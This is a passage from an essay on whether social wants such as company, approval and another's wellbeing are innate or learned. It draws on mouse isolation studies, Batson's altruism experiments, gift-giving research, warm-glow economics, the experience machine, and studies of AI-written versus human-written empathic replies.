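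The learning theorist can reply that a mouse alone in a cage still lacks something, such as the warmth of other bodies, and might want company more because it is cold. The next experiments make this less likely. Liu and colleagues separated some mice from their sisters with a perforated divider that let them hear and smell each other. After three days, these mice were as eager for contact as mice that had been completely alone. Mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to be satisfied by a reunion, and mice bred to lack certain touch-sensitive nerve cells were less eager for contact after isolation.

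Inspired by Harlow, the researchers then offered mice two tunnels, one lined with soft cloth and one bare. Isolated mice went through the cloth tunnel more often, but mice with company had no preference. The isolated mice did not stay in the cloth tunnel longer than the others did, though we might expect them to if they were looking for warmth or shelter. After thirty trips through the cloth tunnel, isolated mice sought less contact with their sisters, while thirty trips through the bare tunnel made no difference. Touching the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation cells and activated about 35% of the reunion cells.

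So a mouse can partly satisfy its want for company with a piece of cloth. It may want only touch, which it usually gets from other mice. Or it may want company, and its brain may use touch as a sign that company is there. The second interpretation fits better with the finding that meeting a strange female did not affect the cells the way a reunion did, since the mouse could presumably touch her too. But the cloth experiments alone don't show which interpretation is right.

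In a second strain of mice, isolation produced a weaker desire for contact and no preference for the cloth tunnel, so touch may matter less to them. Liu and colleagues used only females because isolated males tend to fight or mate. However, Preston's *Why we crave company* describes a 2016 experiment in which the neuroscientist Kay Tye and her colleagues found cells in the brain stem of male mice that also influence how eagerly the animals seek company after a day alone.

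The want also doesn't seem to come from any one group of cells alone. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* reports that temporarily silencing certain cells in the same part of the hypothalamus made isolated female mice investigate other mice less. When the researchers destroyed these cells, the mice investigated others as much as before, possibly because other cells had taken over.

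### How far experience changes the need

More recent work shows how much experience matters even if the need for company is innate. Khaberni's news report on the cells responsible for loneliness describes experiments published in 2026 in which mice spent more time in places they associated with company and avoided places they associated with isolation. This is ordinary learning, but company served as the reward, and the mice were not learning to want company because it brought food.

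After long isolation, by contrast, young mice became less interested in others and more afraid of them, Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026) found in a preprint, *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reviews similar findings and places the change after about two weeks alone. Hunger is different, since a starving mouse does not usually become afraid of food.

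It seems likely that mice inherit a tendency to seek company which develops normally only if they have some. A learning theorist might say instead that these young mice had less chance to learn what company is good for, but that would explain indifference, not fear. Harlow's late adopters, which screamed at the cloth mothers before clinging to them, may have been a milder case of disrupted development.

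Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, propose that past experience also sets how much company an animal needs. In their framework, an animal's social life can vary within a certain range before the animal tries to correct it, and earlier experience shifts that range. Someone from a crowded household and someone who grew up on a remote farm might inherit the same need but start to feel lonely at very different levels of company. The framework is meant to guide research and is not yet an established result.

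Kaur's *New Evidence Links Hunger Neurons to Social Needs in Early Life* reports work at Yale by Marcelo Dietrich and his colleagues on the brain cells that make mice want food. In young mice, but not in adults, these cells also respond to being alone. Returning a young mouse to its siblings quickly reduced the cells' activity. Siblings don't provide milk, so the response is not good evidence that infants want company because it brings milk. The same cells may have evolved to signal two needs that a young animal usually satisfies in the same nest.

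### Smiles and money in the brain

Researchers have made a similar argument about people from brain imaging. If the brain values all rewards on a common scale, a smile and a sum of money that a person values equally should produce similar activity in the same cells. If social rewards have their own circuits, the smile and the money should activate at least partly different cells.

The comparison of money and praise gave each hypothesis some support. Matyjek and colleagues describe similarly mixed findings across the field, with brain activity for social and non-social rewards overlapping in the striatum and differing elsewhere. They add that the difference seems larger when people receive a reward than when they are waiting for it.

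But most of these comparisons are hard to interpret. A typical experiment compares a picture of a smiling face with a picture of a coin. The smile is immediate, lasts only while it is on the screen, and cannot be held. The coin stands for money that the participant will receive later and keep. Any difference in brain activity could come from these features rather than from the smile being social. Some experiments also use a smile as the cue that a smile is coming, so participants get the reward while they are supposed to be waiting for it.

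Matyjek and colleagues suggest comparing smiles with pleasant smells, which are also immediate, brief and intangible. Researchers could also find out how much people would pay for each reward and compare those they value equally. But most human experiments use pictures, whereas Stijovic and colleagues found that animal experiments typically use real encounters. We may learn little from a stranger's photographed smile about what happens in Ana's brain when Ben opens the door.

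Even a perfectly controlled experiment that found overlapping brain activity for smiles and other rewards would not show that people learn to want smiles because of those rewards. Food and money also produce overlapping activity, in a region at the front of the brain that represents how much people value what they expect to get. We know from history and economics, not from the overlap, that people want money because it buys things like food. The overlap would look the same if people wanted food because they could sell it.

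Separate circuits would not prove that social wants are unlearned either. Practised readers have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words, yet writing is too recent for that patch to have evolved by natural selection. Learning can therefore create specialised circuits as well as use general ones. The mouse experiments are more informative because they show what happens to a want when an animal goes without company and when researchers switch the relevant cells on or off.

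### What an innate drive would leave open

Judging from the animal evidence, mammals probably inherit a need for contact with others and don't have to learn it from food. Very simple cues, such as soft cloth, can satisfy this need, but that doesn't show that the animals wanted only the cues.

That does not follow, because a want can have its own evolved basis and still respond to warmth, touch or a face. A male robin defending his territory will attack a bundle of red feathers, because red feathers usually belong to a rival. We don't conclude that robins defend their territories against feathers, or that they first learned to dislike red. Natural selection favours whatever cue works well enough in normal conditions, and for a young monkey, something soft and warm that it can cling to is nearly always its mother.

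The cues that first arouse a want also don't determine what a person eventually wants. Ana may have been born liking faces and gentle touch. This would have drawn her towards particular people, and she would then have learned a great deal about them. She can now want to see Ben when he is in another city, and recognise an email from him as good news, although it involves neither a face nor touch. Alternatively, her inherited liking might have remained a liking for pleasant sensations. Her want would then be innate, but she would still want Ben for what he provides.

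The evidence also covers only some social wants. Monkeys and mice seek contact, but no one knows how to test whether a mouse wants to be liked. The case that Ana's wish for Ben's good opinion comes from an innate drive still depends mostly on how early and reliably people come to care about approval.

A little evidence from mice bears on her wish that he recover. *Neural Circuit for Parenting Also Drives Helping Behavior*, a 2026 report from Technology Networks, describes experiments in which mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting distressed adults. When researchers silenced cells that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted adults less. Comforting another mouse also released dopamine in the reward system, as caring for pups did. The researchers take this to mean that helping is rewarding in itself, which leaves open whether a mouse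 comforts its companion for the companion's sake or for the reward.

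## Do people who help want the other's good or their own pleasure in it?

Psychologists can test people's reasons for helping more directly than those of mice. They can tell a person that she will get a reward without helping, or that she won't get it even if she helps, and see whether she still helps.

Egoism was arguably the dominant view of human motives in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing it against his empathy-altruism hypothesis, the claim that feeling empathy for someone produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). By empathy he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. The hypothesis does not imply that people help strangers for whom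 they feel nothing, or that people who feel empathy have no other motives.

### An easier way to get the private benefit

In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article on this research, compares a single act of help to one equation with two unknowns, because the helper may have wanted the other's good or her own. It suggests changing the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to reach one of the two goals. For example, if somebody stays interested after the grades are in, a better grade was not their ultimate goal.

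Suppose Ana brings Ben soup because hearing him cough through the wall upsets her. A weekend at her sister's would then suit her better, since she would stop hearing him sooner and with less work. If she still makes the soup when she could easily get away, she must want something besides quiet.

According to each egoist explanation of helping, people help to get some private benefit, such as relief, praise or a clear conscience. To test the explanation, an experimenter has to give people a way to get that benefit without helping.

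### Watching Elaine

In the best-known of these experiments, which Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, 44 women students watched another student, Elaine, on a screen. They believed she was in the next room receiving electric shocks while she did a memory task, but she was an actress on videotape. She appeared to be suffering, and said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her frightened of shocks. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

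Batson had some participants read that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which he expected to produce more empathy, and others read that they were very different. He also varied whether participants could leave after watching two rounds of shocks or would have to watch all ten if they did not take her place. The table shows the share who offered to take the shocks.

| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to watch all ten |
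|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the participant | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the participant | 91% | 82% |

Women who thought Elaine was unlike them behaved as egoism predicts. Most left if they could, and most helped if the alternative was to go on watching. Women who thought she was like them helped at high rates in both cases (91% and 82%), so they don't seem to have been helping in order to stop watching. Each group had only eleven women, so those two rates differ by one person.

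Miho Toi and Batson found the same pattern in 1982 with a different victim and a different way of producing empathy. Students heard an interview with Carol, who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen behind in her course. Toi and Batson told some students to imagine how she felt, and others to attend objectively to the information. They also told some that Carol would soon be back in their class in a wheelchair, and others that she would study at home. Students who had stayed objective helped much less if they would not have to see her, but whether they would see her made little difference to those who had imagined her feelings.

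These experiments gave people a choice like that of Broad's priest, who could have stayed at home and forgotten the lepers. But critics noticed that someone who has felt for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving the building, and might help her so as to have a peaceful evening.

Two later experiments therefore varied how easily people could stop thinking about someone in need. The researchers led participants to believe that a training technique would make them either remember or forget a story about a woman who needed help. Those who felt empathy were still willing to help when they expected to forget her. A hedonist could answer that they did not really believe they would forget, or that they wanted relief in the few minutes before the technique took effect. Both answers are possible, but there is little reason to accept either except to save the theory.

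### Guilt, praise and a better mood

Some helping is an attempt to feel better. In 1973 Robert Cialdini and two colleagues had people cause or witness an accident that harmed someone. This usually made them more helpful, even towards people other than the victim. But if they received money or praise before they had a chance to help, they were no more helpful than people who had seen no accident. Apparently the money or praise had already made them feel better, as helping would have.

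In 1988 Batson and his colleagues reported five experiments on whether people who feel empathy help to gain rewards or avoid guilt. In one, participants expected a chance to spare another person from shocks, but some then learned that the person would be spared without their help. This should have disappointed anyone who wanted the satisfaction of being the helper. Participants who felt empathy were as pleased as if they had spared the person themselves, just as Ana was pleased when another neighbour's soup cured Ben.

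Three of the other experiments gave people a good excuse for refusing, such as being told that most of those asked before had said no. People who help to avoid guilt or shame should help less when they have an excuse, but the excuses reduced helping mainly among people who felt little empathy. In the last experiment, participants named the ink colour of various words while deciding whether to help. People tend to do this more slowly when a word relates to something on their minds. Among participants who felt empathy, those more willing to help were slower on words about the victim, but not on words about reward or punishment.

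Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), who criticize Batson, call it especially impressive that his hypothesis survived so many egoist alternatives. But one egoist alternative fits the participants who were pleased to be spared the job of helping. They may have wanted the pleasure of knowing that the other person was all right, however that came about.

### Helping for the joy of seeing relief

Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed this explanation in 1989, and it comes closest to Ana's wish for a smile. On their account, people who feel empathy help in order to share the other person's joy when things improve. They would have no reason to help someone whose recovery they would never hear about. The researchers told some potential helpers that they would learn how the person got on, and told others that they would not. They concluded that people who feel empathy help more than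 others only when they expect to learn the outcome.

Batson and his colleagues tested the explanation again in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first of three experiments, participants could help a young woman in need. Some believed that if they helped, they would later hear how she had improved, and others believed they would not hear. The second group were in much the same position as Ana when she leaves soup for Ben the day before she goes abroad.

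In the other two experiments, participants learned how likely it was that somebody in need had improved, then chose whether to hear an update. People who are after shared joy should be keener to listen as the odds improve. Suppose good news would give such a listener 10 units of pleasure and bad news 10 units of distress. If the chance of improvement is 80%, she can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from listening, but if it is 20%, she can expect −6 and should decline. People who care about the person may want to know even when the news is probably bad, as a hospital patient's relatives do.

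None of the three experiments produced the pattern that the joy explanation predicts. They are better evidence than the Elaine experiment against the idea that people help in order to see a smile, because they removed that benefit, or something very like it. People may still enjoy seeing others recover, as Butler's defenders would expect.

These experiments can't rule out one private pleasure, because a helper who will hear nothing more can still imagine the young woman doing better. But if people help in order to enjoy imagining this, it is odd that they take on real burdens, since a person can imagine a happy ending without doing anything. The hedonist has to add that imagining it satisfies people only if they believe it is true.

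### What the experiments have and haven't settled

Cialdini and his colleagues gave a different reply in 1997. Similarity and imagining another's feelings may produce sympathy, but they may also lead people to see part of themselves in the other person. Helping the other would then be a way of helping oneself, and empathy would accompany this sense of oneness without causing the help. The reply fits the Elaine experiment, since the women who helped most had just read that she was like them.

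May doubts that a sense of oneness with another person can explain helping in an egoistic way. Nobody who feels for a friend literally believes that she has two bodies. If the claim is instead that the boundary between self and other blurs, she should act as if confused about who needs help. But Ana doesn't hesitate over which of them should take Ben's medicine, and she wants to bring down his fever. Feeling that she has a lot in common with Ben may well explain why she cares about his fever and not a stranger's, much as Broad thought most kindness depends on some tie to oneself.

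In a 2010 review of the evidence, the philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder concluded that Batson's group had made real progress and seriously weakened several versions of egoism, but had not resolved the debate. Experiments probably cannot resolve it, because an experiment can remove only the benefits its designers thought of, and egoists can always suggest another.

May notes that a major attraction of egoism is its simplicity, because it traces all behaviour to a single source. But egoism becomes less simple, and so less attractive, when egoists have to propose relief to explain one experiment, guilt for the next, then joy, then a merged self. The supposition that people sometimes want someone else to be all right explains all of these results. This doesn't prove that egoism is false, but we settle most questions about hidden causes with the same kind of argument.

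Most of the experiments compare people told to imagine the victim's feelings with people told to stay objective. When William McAuliffe and his colleagues pooled such experiments in 2020, they found that people who imagined the victim's feelings felt more empathy than those who tried to stay objective, but hardly more than those given no instructions. The difference may therefore arise mainly because people told to stay objective hold back sympathy they would otherwise feel. This does little to weaken the hypothesis, since it suggests that people ordinarily feel about as much empathy as the "high empathy" group.

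In a 2019 study, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and Gari Walkowitz led people to feel empathy for another player, then let them divide real money with that player. The empathy did not make them more generous. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz also point out that people may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear from a questionnaire asking how "sympathetic" and "caring" they feel. Some people in the older experiments may therefore have reported empathy out of politeness. But Batson's hypothesis is about people in need, and a player who starts with less money is not in trouble the way Carol was.

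### Gifts that draw a bigger smile

A birthday present rarely meets an urgent need, and the giver is usually there when the recipient opens it. Adelle Yang and Oleg Urminsky found that on such occasions givers often choose the present that will get a smile over one that would be a better gift. *The Smile-Seeking Hypothesis* (2018) reports six of their studies, and Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Anticipated Affective Reactions in Gift-Giving Decisions* (2016), describes a larger set.

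The argument depends on separating the reaction to a gift from its lasting value, which one of the dissertation's studies tried to do. Yang gave 115 students a Starbucks gift card worth either $5 immediately or $6 in two weeks, and recorded their faces on camera. On a seven-point scale, observers rated the faces of students with the immediate card 4.68 on average, and those of students with the larger card 3.75. The students rated the larger card as slightly more useful and valuable, though the difference could have been chance. In another study, of 58 pairs of friends, 41% of givers chose the immediate card, but only 19% of recipients wanted it.

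This doesn't show that givers put a smile ahead of their friends' good. In a separate group of students, 80% thought recipients would prefer the immediate card. Givers who made the same mistake could have chosen that card out of pure kindness. Yang suspects that the mistake comes from wanting the smile, because people tend to believe what suits them.

Her study of Valentine's Day presents deals with this better. The day before the holiday, 295 people in relationships compared three pairs of similarly priced gifts. Men chose what to give, and women chose what they would like to receive. Participants expected one gift in each pair to draw a slightly stronger reaction, but expected the partner to appreciate the other gift more overall.

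| Gift with the stronger expected reaction | The alternative | Givers who chose the first | Receivers who chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen roses in bloom | Two dozen buds about to open | 44% | 32% |
| A bouquet | A bonsai | 40% | 28% |
| A basket of cookies | A basket of fruit | 73% | 61% |

The bigger the difference a giver expected between his partner's reactions to two gifts, the more it influenced his choice. Differences in how much he thought she would appreciate the gifts had no measurable effect. The receivers took both reactions and appreciation into account.

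The figures are weaker than the conclusion suggests. In two of the three pairs, most men chose the gift with more lasting value, and receivers, like givers, usually preferred cookies to fruit. The gap between givers and receivers was about 12 percentage points in each pair. Since all the givers were men and all the receivers women, some of it may reflect differences between men's and women's tastes rather than between giving and receiving. An experiment summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Pick Gifts That Will “Wow” Rather Than Satisfy Recipients* avoids this problem by having 357 people imagine either giving wedding mugs or being part of the couple who received them. Givers thought the couple would be equally satisfied with personalised mugs and more comfortable ones, but preferred the personalised pair because they expected a bigger reaction to it. People imagining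 themselves as the couple did not share this preference.

Yang tested whether people choose gifts differently when they can't see the recipient smile. She asked 135 people to choose a house-warming present for Iron Man, the film hero in a metal suit. They could give him a fifty-dollar card that he could use at once or a sixty-dollar card that he could use in two weeks, and either would cost them fifty dollars. Half the participants had seen pictures of him with his face showing and half with his visor down. Of those who had seen his face, 57% chose the immediate card, compared with 38% of those who had seen only the mask. The two groups hardly differed in their guesses about which card he would choose for himself.

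This study used Batson's method but got a different result. Taking away the chance to see the recipient's reaction changed the choice of gift, so some givers must have wanted to see it. The shift amounted to fewer than one giver in five, and with 135 people it was only just statistically significant. A similar study, in which the recipient's feedback would come late, found a smaller shift that was not quite significant. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Lousy at Choosing Gifts* describes the published result as givers becoming more practical when they would not see the reaction.

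Real Christmas presents show the same pattern. Three days before Christmas 2015, 198 people told Yang about three gifts each had ready. They had chosen presents they thought would draw stronger reactions when they expected to see them unwrapped (6.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they expected to be absent (5.7). The presents did not differ reliably in how much givers thought people would appreciate them overall. So givers who expected to be absent put less weight on the reaction but still cared whether the person would appreciate the present, which they would have had no reason to do if they wanted only to see a smile.

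A survey the year before asked 87 givers in January about the presents they had given. They had enjoyed giving a present more if they thought the recipient had been happy on receiving it, but not if they thought the recipient was still happy with it a month later. This may not count against the idea that givers care about the other's good, because the survey asked how much they had enjoyed giving the present, and people naturally answer that by remembering the moment. A father may have enjoyed giving his daughter a bicycle because she looked happy on Christmas morning, and still be glad in June that she rides it.

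In the most telling study, which Yang mentions only briefly, she told givers about two presents that recipients liked equally. The recipient would get both, one from the giver and one from someone else. Givers chose which one to hand over, and they strongly preferred the one that would draw the bigger reaction. Their choice could not affect what the recipient ended up with, so the preference cannot have been about the recipient's possessions, and givers wanted the bigger reaction to be directed at them.

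The givers may have wanted more than a pleasant feeling. Yang regards other people's happy expressions as gratifying in themselves, which agrees with the basic-reward view. But a mask takes away a pleasant sight, a sign of affection, and the moment in which two people are pleased with each other, all at once. A giver who mainly wanted lasting affection should perhaps have given the bonsai, which would remind the recipient of him for years, so the preference for bouquets suggests that many givers want something more immediate. The experiments don't yet show whether they want to see the happy face or share the moment.

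### Warm glow and the economists' test

Economists also suspected that givers want something besides the result. In 1989 and 1990, James Andreoni called the satisfaction people take in their own giving, apart from what the gift achieves, "warm glow". It differs from the pleasure of seeing someone smile because a donor can feel it alone while writing a cheque.

In principle, we can test this by looking at how people's giving changes when others give more. If Ana cares only that Ben has enough to eat, a pound's worth of food from somebody else is as good as a pound's worth from her, so she should give less when others give more. Economists call this crowding out. If she cares about her own part in feeding him, other people's gifts are no substitute for hers.

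Let x be the money Ana keeps, g her own gift and G everything that Ben gets, including her gift. Suppose she chooses g to make

ln x + a ln G + b ln g

as large as possible, where a measures how much she cares about what Ben gets and b how much she cares about giving it herself. The logarithms mean that each further pound matters less than the last. She starts with £100, and the council may tax her and spend the money on food for Ben.

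| Council's tax and food for Ben | Ana's gift if she cares only about what he gets (a = 0.25, b = 0) | If she cares only about her own gift (a = 0, b = 0.25) | If she cares about both (a = 0.25, b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £20 | £20 | £23 |
| £10 | £10 | £18 | £15 |
| £20 | £0 | £16 | £9 |

If Ana cares only about the result, she wants to keep £80 and have Ben get £20, so she cuts her gift by a pound for every pound the council taxes from her and gives to Ben. Crowding out is then 100%. If she cares only about her own gift, she gives a fifth of the income she has left after the tax, so her gift falls by 20p for each pound of tax, and crowding out is only 20%.

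In the mixed case, the first £10 from the council reduces her gift by about £8, but the next £10 reduces it by only about £6. As Ben's cupboard fills up, his need motivates her less, and her wish to give something herself accounts for more of what she does. An economist who measured crowding out only once could therefore badly misjudge how much she cares about Ben. She would look almost purely concerned for him when others give little, and much less so when they give a lot.

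In *Why Do People Give?* (2017), Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie built an experiment around this point. They paired each participant with a child whose home had been through a serious fire, and let the participant pay for books for that child. Another source also contributed, and the researchers varied that contribution and the participant's own money to measure crowding out when others gave little and when they gave a lot. Crowding out was weaker when others gave a lot, as expected if people give both for the child's benefit and for the warm glow of giving. But the researchers estimated that the warm glow was weak, and that concern for what the child received explained most of the giving.

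That result is striking because a common reason for believing in warm glow is that government grants to charities crowd out only part of private donations. Ordinary donations differ from the experiment in ways that could explain this partial crowding out. A donor may not know about the grant, may take it as a sign that the charity is good, or may think the need is too large for the grant to matter. In the experiment there was one child, a known sum and nobody else to help. When people can see exactly what their money will do, they seem to respond mostly to that.

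Crowding out can separate a concern for the result from a concern for one's own part in it, but not from the pleasure of knowing the result. Like the earlier weight on Ben's payoff, the value of *a* could be large because Ana wants Ben to eat or because she enjoys thinking about his full cupboard. Telling these apart takes an experiment like Batson's, in which people will never learn the result.

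Caring about one's own part in helping may not be a wish for pleasure either. A mother who wants to teach her son to swim might be disappointed to find that his school has already taught him, even if he swims just as well. She may have wanted to do this with him, and the relationship view describes that better than "glow" does. Andreoni and his colleagues have said that the term began as a placeholder for more specific motives.

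People may also give to avoid feeling guilty. Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman had Salvation Army collectors stand at the doors of a supermarket. When a collector spoke to shoppers and asked them to give, donations went up, but many shoppers went out of their way to use another door. Shoppers who only wanted to help the poor had no reason to avoid the collector, and those who wanted a warm glow should have walked towards her. The people who used the other door seem to have expected to give in if someone asked, or to feel guilty if they didn't. They resemble the women who thought Elaine was unlike them and left after two rounds.

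### How the same person can pass one test and fail another

Batson found that people who felt empathy still helped when they had no chance to learn whether things turned out well. In Yang's study, some givers changed their minds when they could not see the recipient's face. These findings are consistent if a person can want both the other's good and their own pleasure in it.

Suppose Ana puts a weight of 0.4 on Ben's good, as before, and seeing him smile is worth 3 to her. When he is ill, soup is worth 15 to him, and the effort of making it is a loss of 5 to her. If she will see him smile, making the soup is worth 0.4 × 15 + 3 − 5 = 4 to her. If she won't, it is worth 1, so she still makes it. An experimenter who took away the smile would see her make the soup anyway, and might wrongly conclude that she never cared about the smile.

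Now it is Ben's birthday, and she can give him flowers or a plant at the same price. He would get 5 from the flowers and 6 from the plant, but his smile would be worth 3 to her if she gave him flowers and 2 if she gave him the plant. The flowers come to 0.4 × 5 + 3 = 5, and the plant to 0.4 × 6 + 2 = 4.4, so she gives him flowers. If she had to post the present, she wouldn't see him smile. The flowers would then come to 2 and the plant to 2.4, so she would send the plant. Her motives are the same as when she made the soup, but the choice now makes only a small difference to Ben, so a modest wish to see him smile can decide it.

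So a yes-or-no test can miss a real motive if another is strong enough to produce the same choice alone. Batson's experiments show that people who felt empathy would help without the private benefits he removed, but don't show that they had no interest in those benefits. Yang's experiments show that givers want the smile, but not that they would give up much for it. In the example, Ana would switch to the plant if it were worth more than 7.5 to Ben.

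Nobody seems to have looked for that switching point in real givers. Yang and Urminsky expect the wish for a good reaction to affect medical, financial and career decisions that people make for others, according to the Association for Psychological Science. It may well do so when the options are about equally good, or when the person deciding can't tell which is better. A doctor who cares about her patient might choose the more cheerful of two equally good ways to explain a treatment. To make her prescribe the worse drug, the wish for a smile would have to be much stronger than anything measured in studies of gift-giving.

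## Would a perfect substitute satisfy the want?

Batson and Yang removed a benefit and tested whether people still helped, or still chose the same present. We can also keep the benefit and change its source. Economists call two goods perfect substitutes for someone who will always swap one for the other at a fixed rate, as most people would with two brands of sugar. On the provision view, Ben's smile should have perfect substitutes, at least in principle.

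### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known substitute in philosophy. In the version from his 1989 book *The Examined Life*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints, the machine can give its user any experiences she likes for the rest of her life, including "loving someone and being loved in return". Other people can use one too, so she need not stay outside to look after them. Once inside, she forgets that she chose to enter. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

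A hedonist can usually explain why a fake disappoints. Ana enjoys Ben's smile more if she believes he means it, much as people can enjoy a wine more if they think it was expensive. So she can prefer a sincere smile to an insincere one and still want only pleasure. This explanation doesn't work for Nozick's machine, because a user who has forgotten she is in it believes the people around her are real and gets all the pleasure that belief brings.

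Most people say they would refuse. In a 2014 survey by Dan Weijers, 84% of participants turned down an earlier version of the offer, and in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71% turned down a shorter one. But about a third of the refusers in Weijers's survey seemed to ignore the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

Some philosophers in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr refused to enter Nozick's experience machine because of their families. One wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as breaking the rules of the thought experiment, since Nozick asked readers to set aside their duties to others. That is fair if the question is which life would be better for the person choosing, but these may be the survey's most interesting answers about what people want. The machine could have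 given this philosopher a husband and son who seemed identical to the real ones. The answer may express duty more than a want for company, but either way it concerns those two people rather than the experience of having a family.

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked 72 undergraduates to imagine learning that they had lived in a machine all along, and to say whether they would now leave it. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse Nozick's machine may simply be reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that a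 dislike of risk may influence the choice.

People's preference for the life they already have clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. If it were, 70% or 80% of the students should have chosen to stay in the machine, roughly the share of people who refuse to enter it. Fewer than half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. Each version had only about two dozen students, so these shares are rough.

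Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's story is not a true mirror image of Nozick's, and Weijers agrees that the two differ in how they treat relationships. In De Brigard's story, a student who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever known and may have nobody outside. So some of what looks like habit may be attachment to particular people. This attachment would not support the view that people value reality, since the student's friends in the machine are simulations, but it fits the relationship view.

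Weijers tried to remove the effect of habit by having people choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, including most of her happiest moments. A small majority, 55%, chose the machine for her, but this change also removed the participants' own families and friends from the choice. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives similar pleasure but leaves a person in touch with the world. The pill was accepted by 53% of people, compared with 29% for the machine. Many people who turn down the machine therefore seem not to mind artificial pleasure itself, but may mind losing touch with the world and the people in it.

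### The man who dies happy

Shelly Kagan described two businessmen who have exactly the same experiences, with no machine involved. One has a loving family and the respect of his colleagues. The other's family despises him, and everyone who praises him is pretending for personal gain, but he dies happy without finding out.

Most people think the first man had the better life, although both lives felt equally good. In a 2017 survey by Richard Rowland, more than 90% said a stranger should choose a life in touch with reality over an equally pleasant one in the machine. But Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give.

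Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral feelings distort such comparisons. We may prefer the real life because it does more for the world, not because it is better for the person who lives it. Even someone who is 90% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the sincere family for the businessman, because it is just as good for him if that belief is true and better for him if it is false.

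The comparison would be more informative if choosing the sincere family meant giving something up. Suppose a man could choose between the two lives in advance, and the deceived life came with better dinners. If he still chose the sincere family, he would be giving up pleasure for something he would never notice. The more of these dinners he would give up, the less his choice would look like a tiebreaker.

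The hedonist's usual answer doesn't work here, because both men believe their families love them. But the hedonist can point to how a person feels when choosing. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that even preferences that seem to conflict with hedonism come from a desire for pleasure. On one version of this idea, the thought of a future deception upsets Ana now, and she rejects the deception to end that feeling.

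Following Batson's method, we could test this by offering Ana a pill that stops the thought from upsetting her, followed by a lifetime of perfectly faked affection from Ben and some money. If she wants only relief, she should prefer this to Ben's real affection. If she refuses, she must want something besides relief. The hedonist could reply that the thought of the pill upsets her too, and say the same about a second pill that would make her comfortable with the first. By then it is much more natural to say that the offers upset her because she wants Ben to be sincere.

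Some people want not to be deceived, even if they would never know. A hedonist can call this want irrational but cannot plausibly explain it as a want for pleasure. Not everybody has it, or has it strongly, since roughly one in six of Weijers's participants did not turn down the experience machine.

A learning theorist can explain this want more easily than a hedonist can. Ana may have learned to value Ben's fondness because it came with other good things. She can now judge a plan by whether Ben will be fond of her. A plan fails by that standard if he only pretends to be, no matter how she would feel at the time.

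### Genuine and polite smiles

Most fakes are imperfect. A genuine smile, unlike a polite one, makes tiny wrinkles at the corners of the eyes. In 2011 Danielle Shore and Erin Heerey measured how much people care about the difference. According to MSNBC's *How to spot a fake smile*, their 36 students won money from four opponents, each of whom marked a win with either a genuine or a polite smile. When the students later chose whom to play, they preferred the genuine smilers, even over polite smilers who were more likely to pay out.

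Bangor University's *Researchers measure the value of a smile* puts the price of a genuine smile at just over a third of a penny. Heerey noted that two people may exchange 10 or 20 such smiles in a short conversation, which would come to 3p to 7p. That could affect a choice between similar shops, but not if one of them is much cheaper.

Heerey and Gilder's study of rejected students gives a better reason to think that a polite smile is not just a weaker version of a genuine one. If both kinds of smile supplied the same good in different amounts, rejection should have made the students less fussy about smiles, as hunger makes people less fussy about food. Instead it made them fussier, lowering the value of polite smiles but not of genuine ones.

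Yet the opponents in this game were not real. A computer showed the students photographs, and they gave up chances to win money to see smiles that looked sincere. A hedonist can say that they were paying for a pleasant sight. Or they may have been responding to a cue that normally means goodwill, as the robin responds to red feathers. The game shows that people can tell a good fake from a bad one and will pay for the difference, but it does not show that they would reject a perfect fake.

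### The same words from a machine

Chatbots allow a closer comparison, because researchers can keep a message the same and change only who people believe wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that did this, with 6,282 participants. The researchers gave people AI-generated replies to emotional situations and told some that a person had written them. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The more they suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI, the less empathic they found the reply.

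In a student project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, Zhao (2025) repeated the study with 272 people and a different AI model. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average, and the group told that a human wrote them gave scores less than a point higher.

The label mattered most when a reply expressed shared feeling or concern. In Zhao's replication, it made no clear difference to how well people thought the writer understood them. We would expect this if feeling and concern require someone who has them. "I'm so sorry" means little to Ana unless the writer is sorry, but a description of her situation can be accurate whoever or whatever wrote it.

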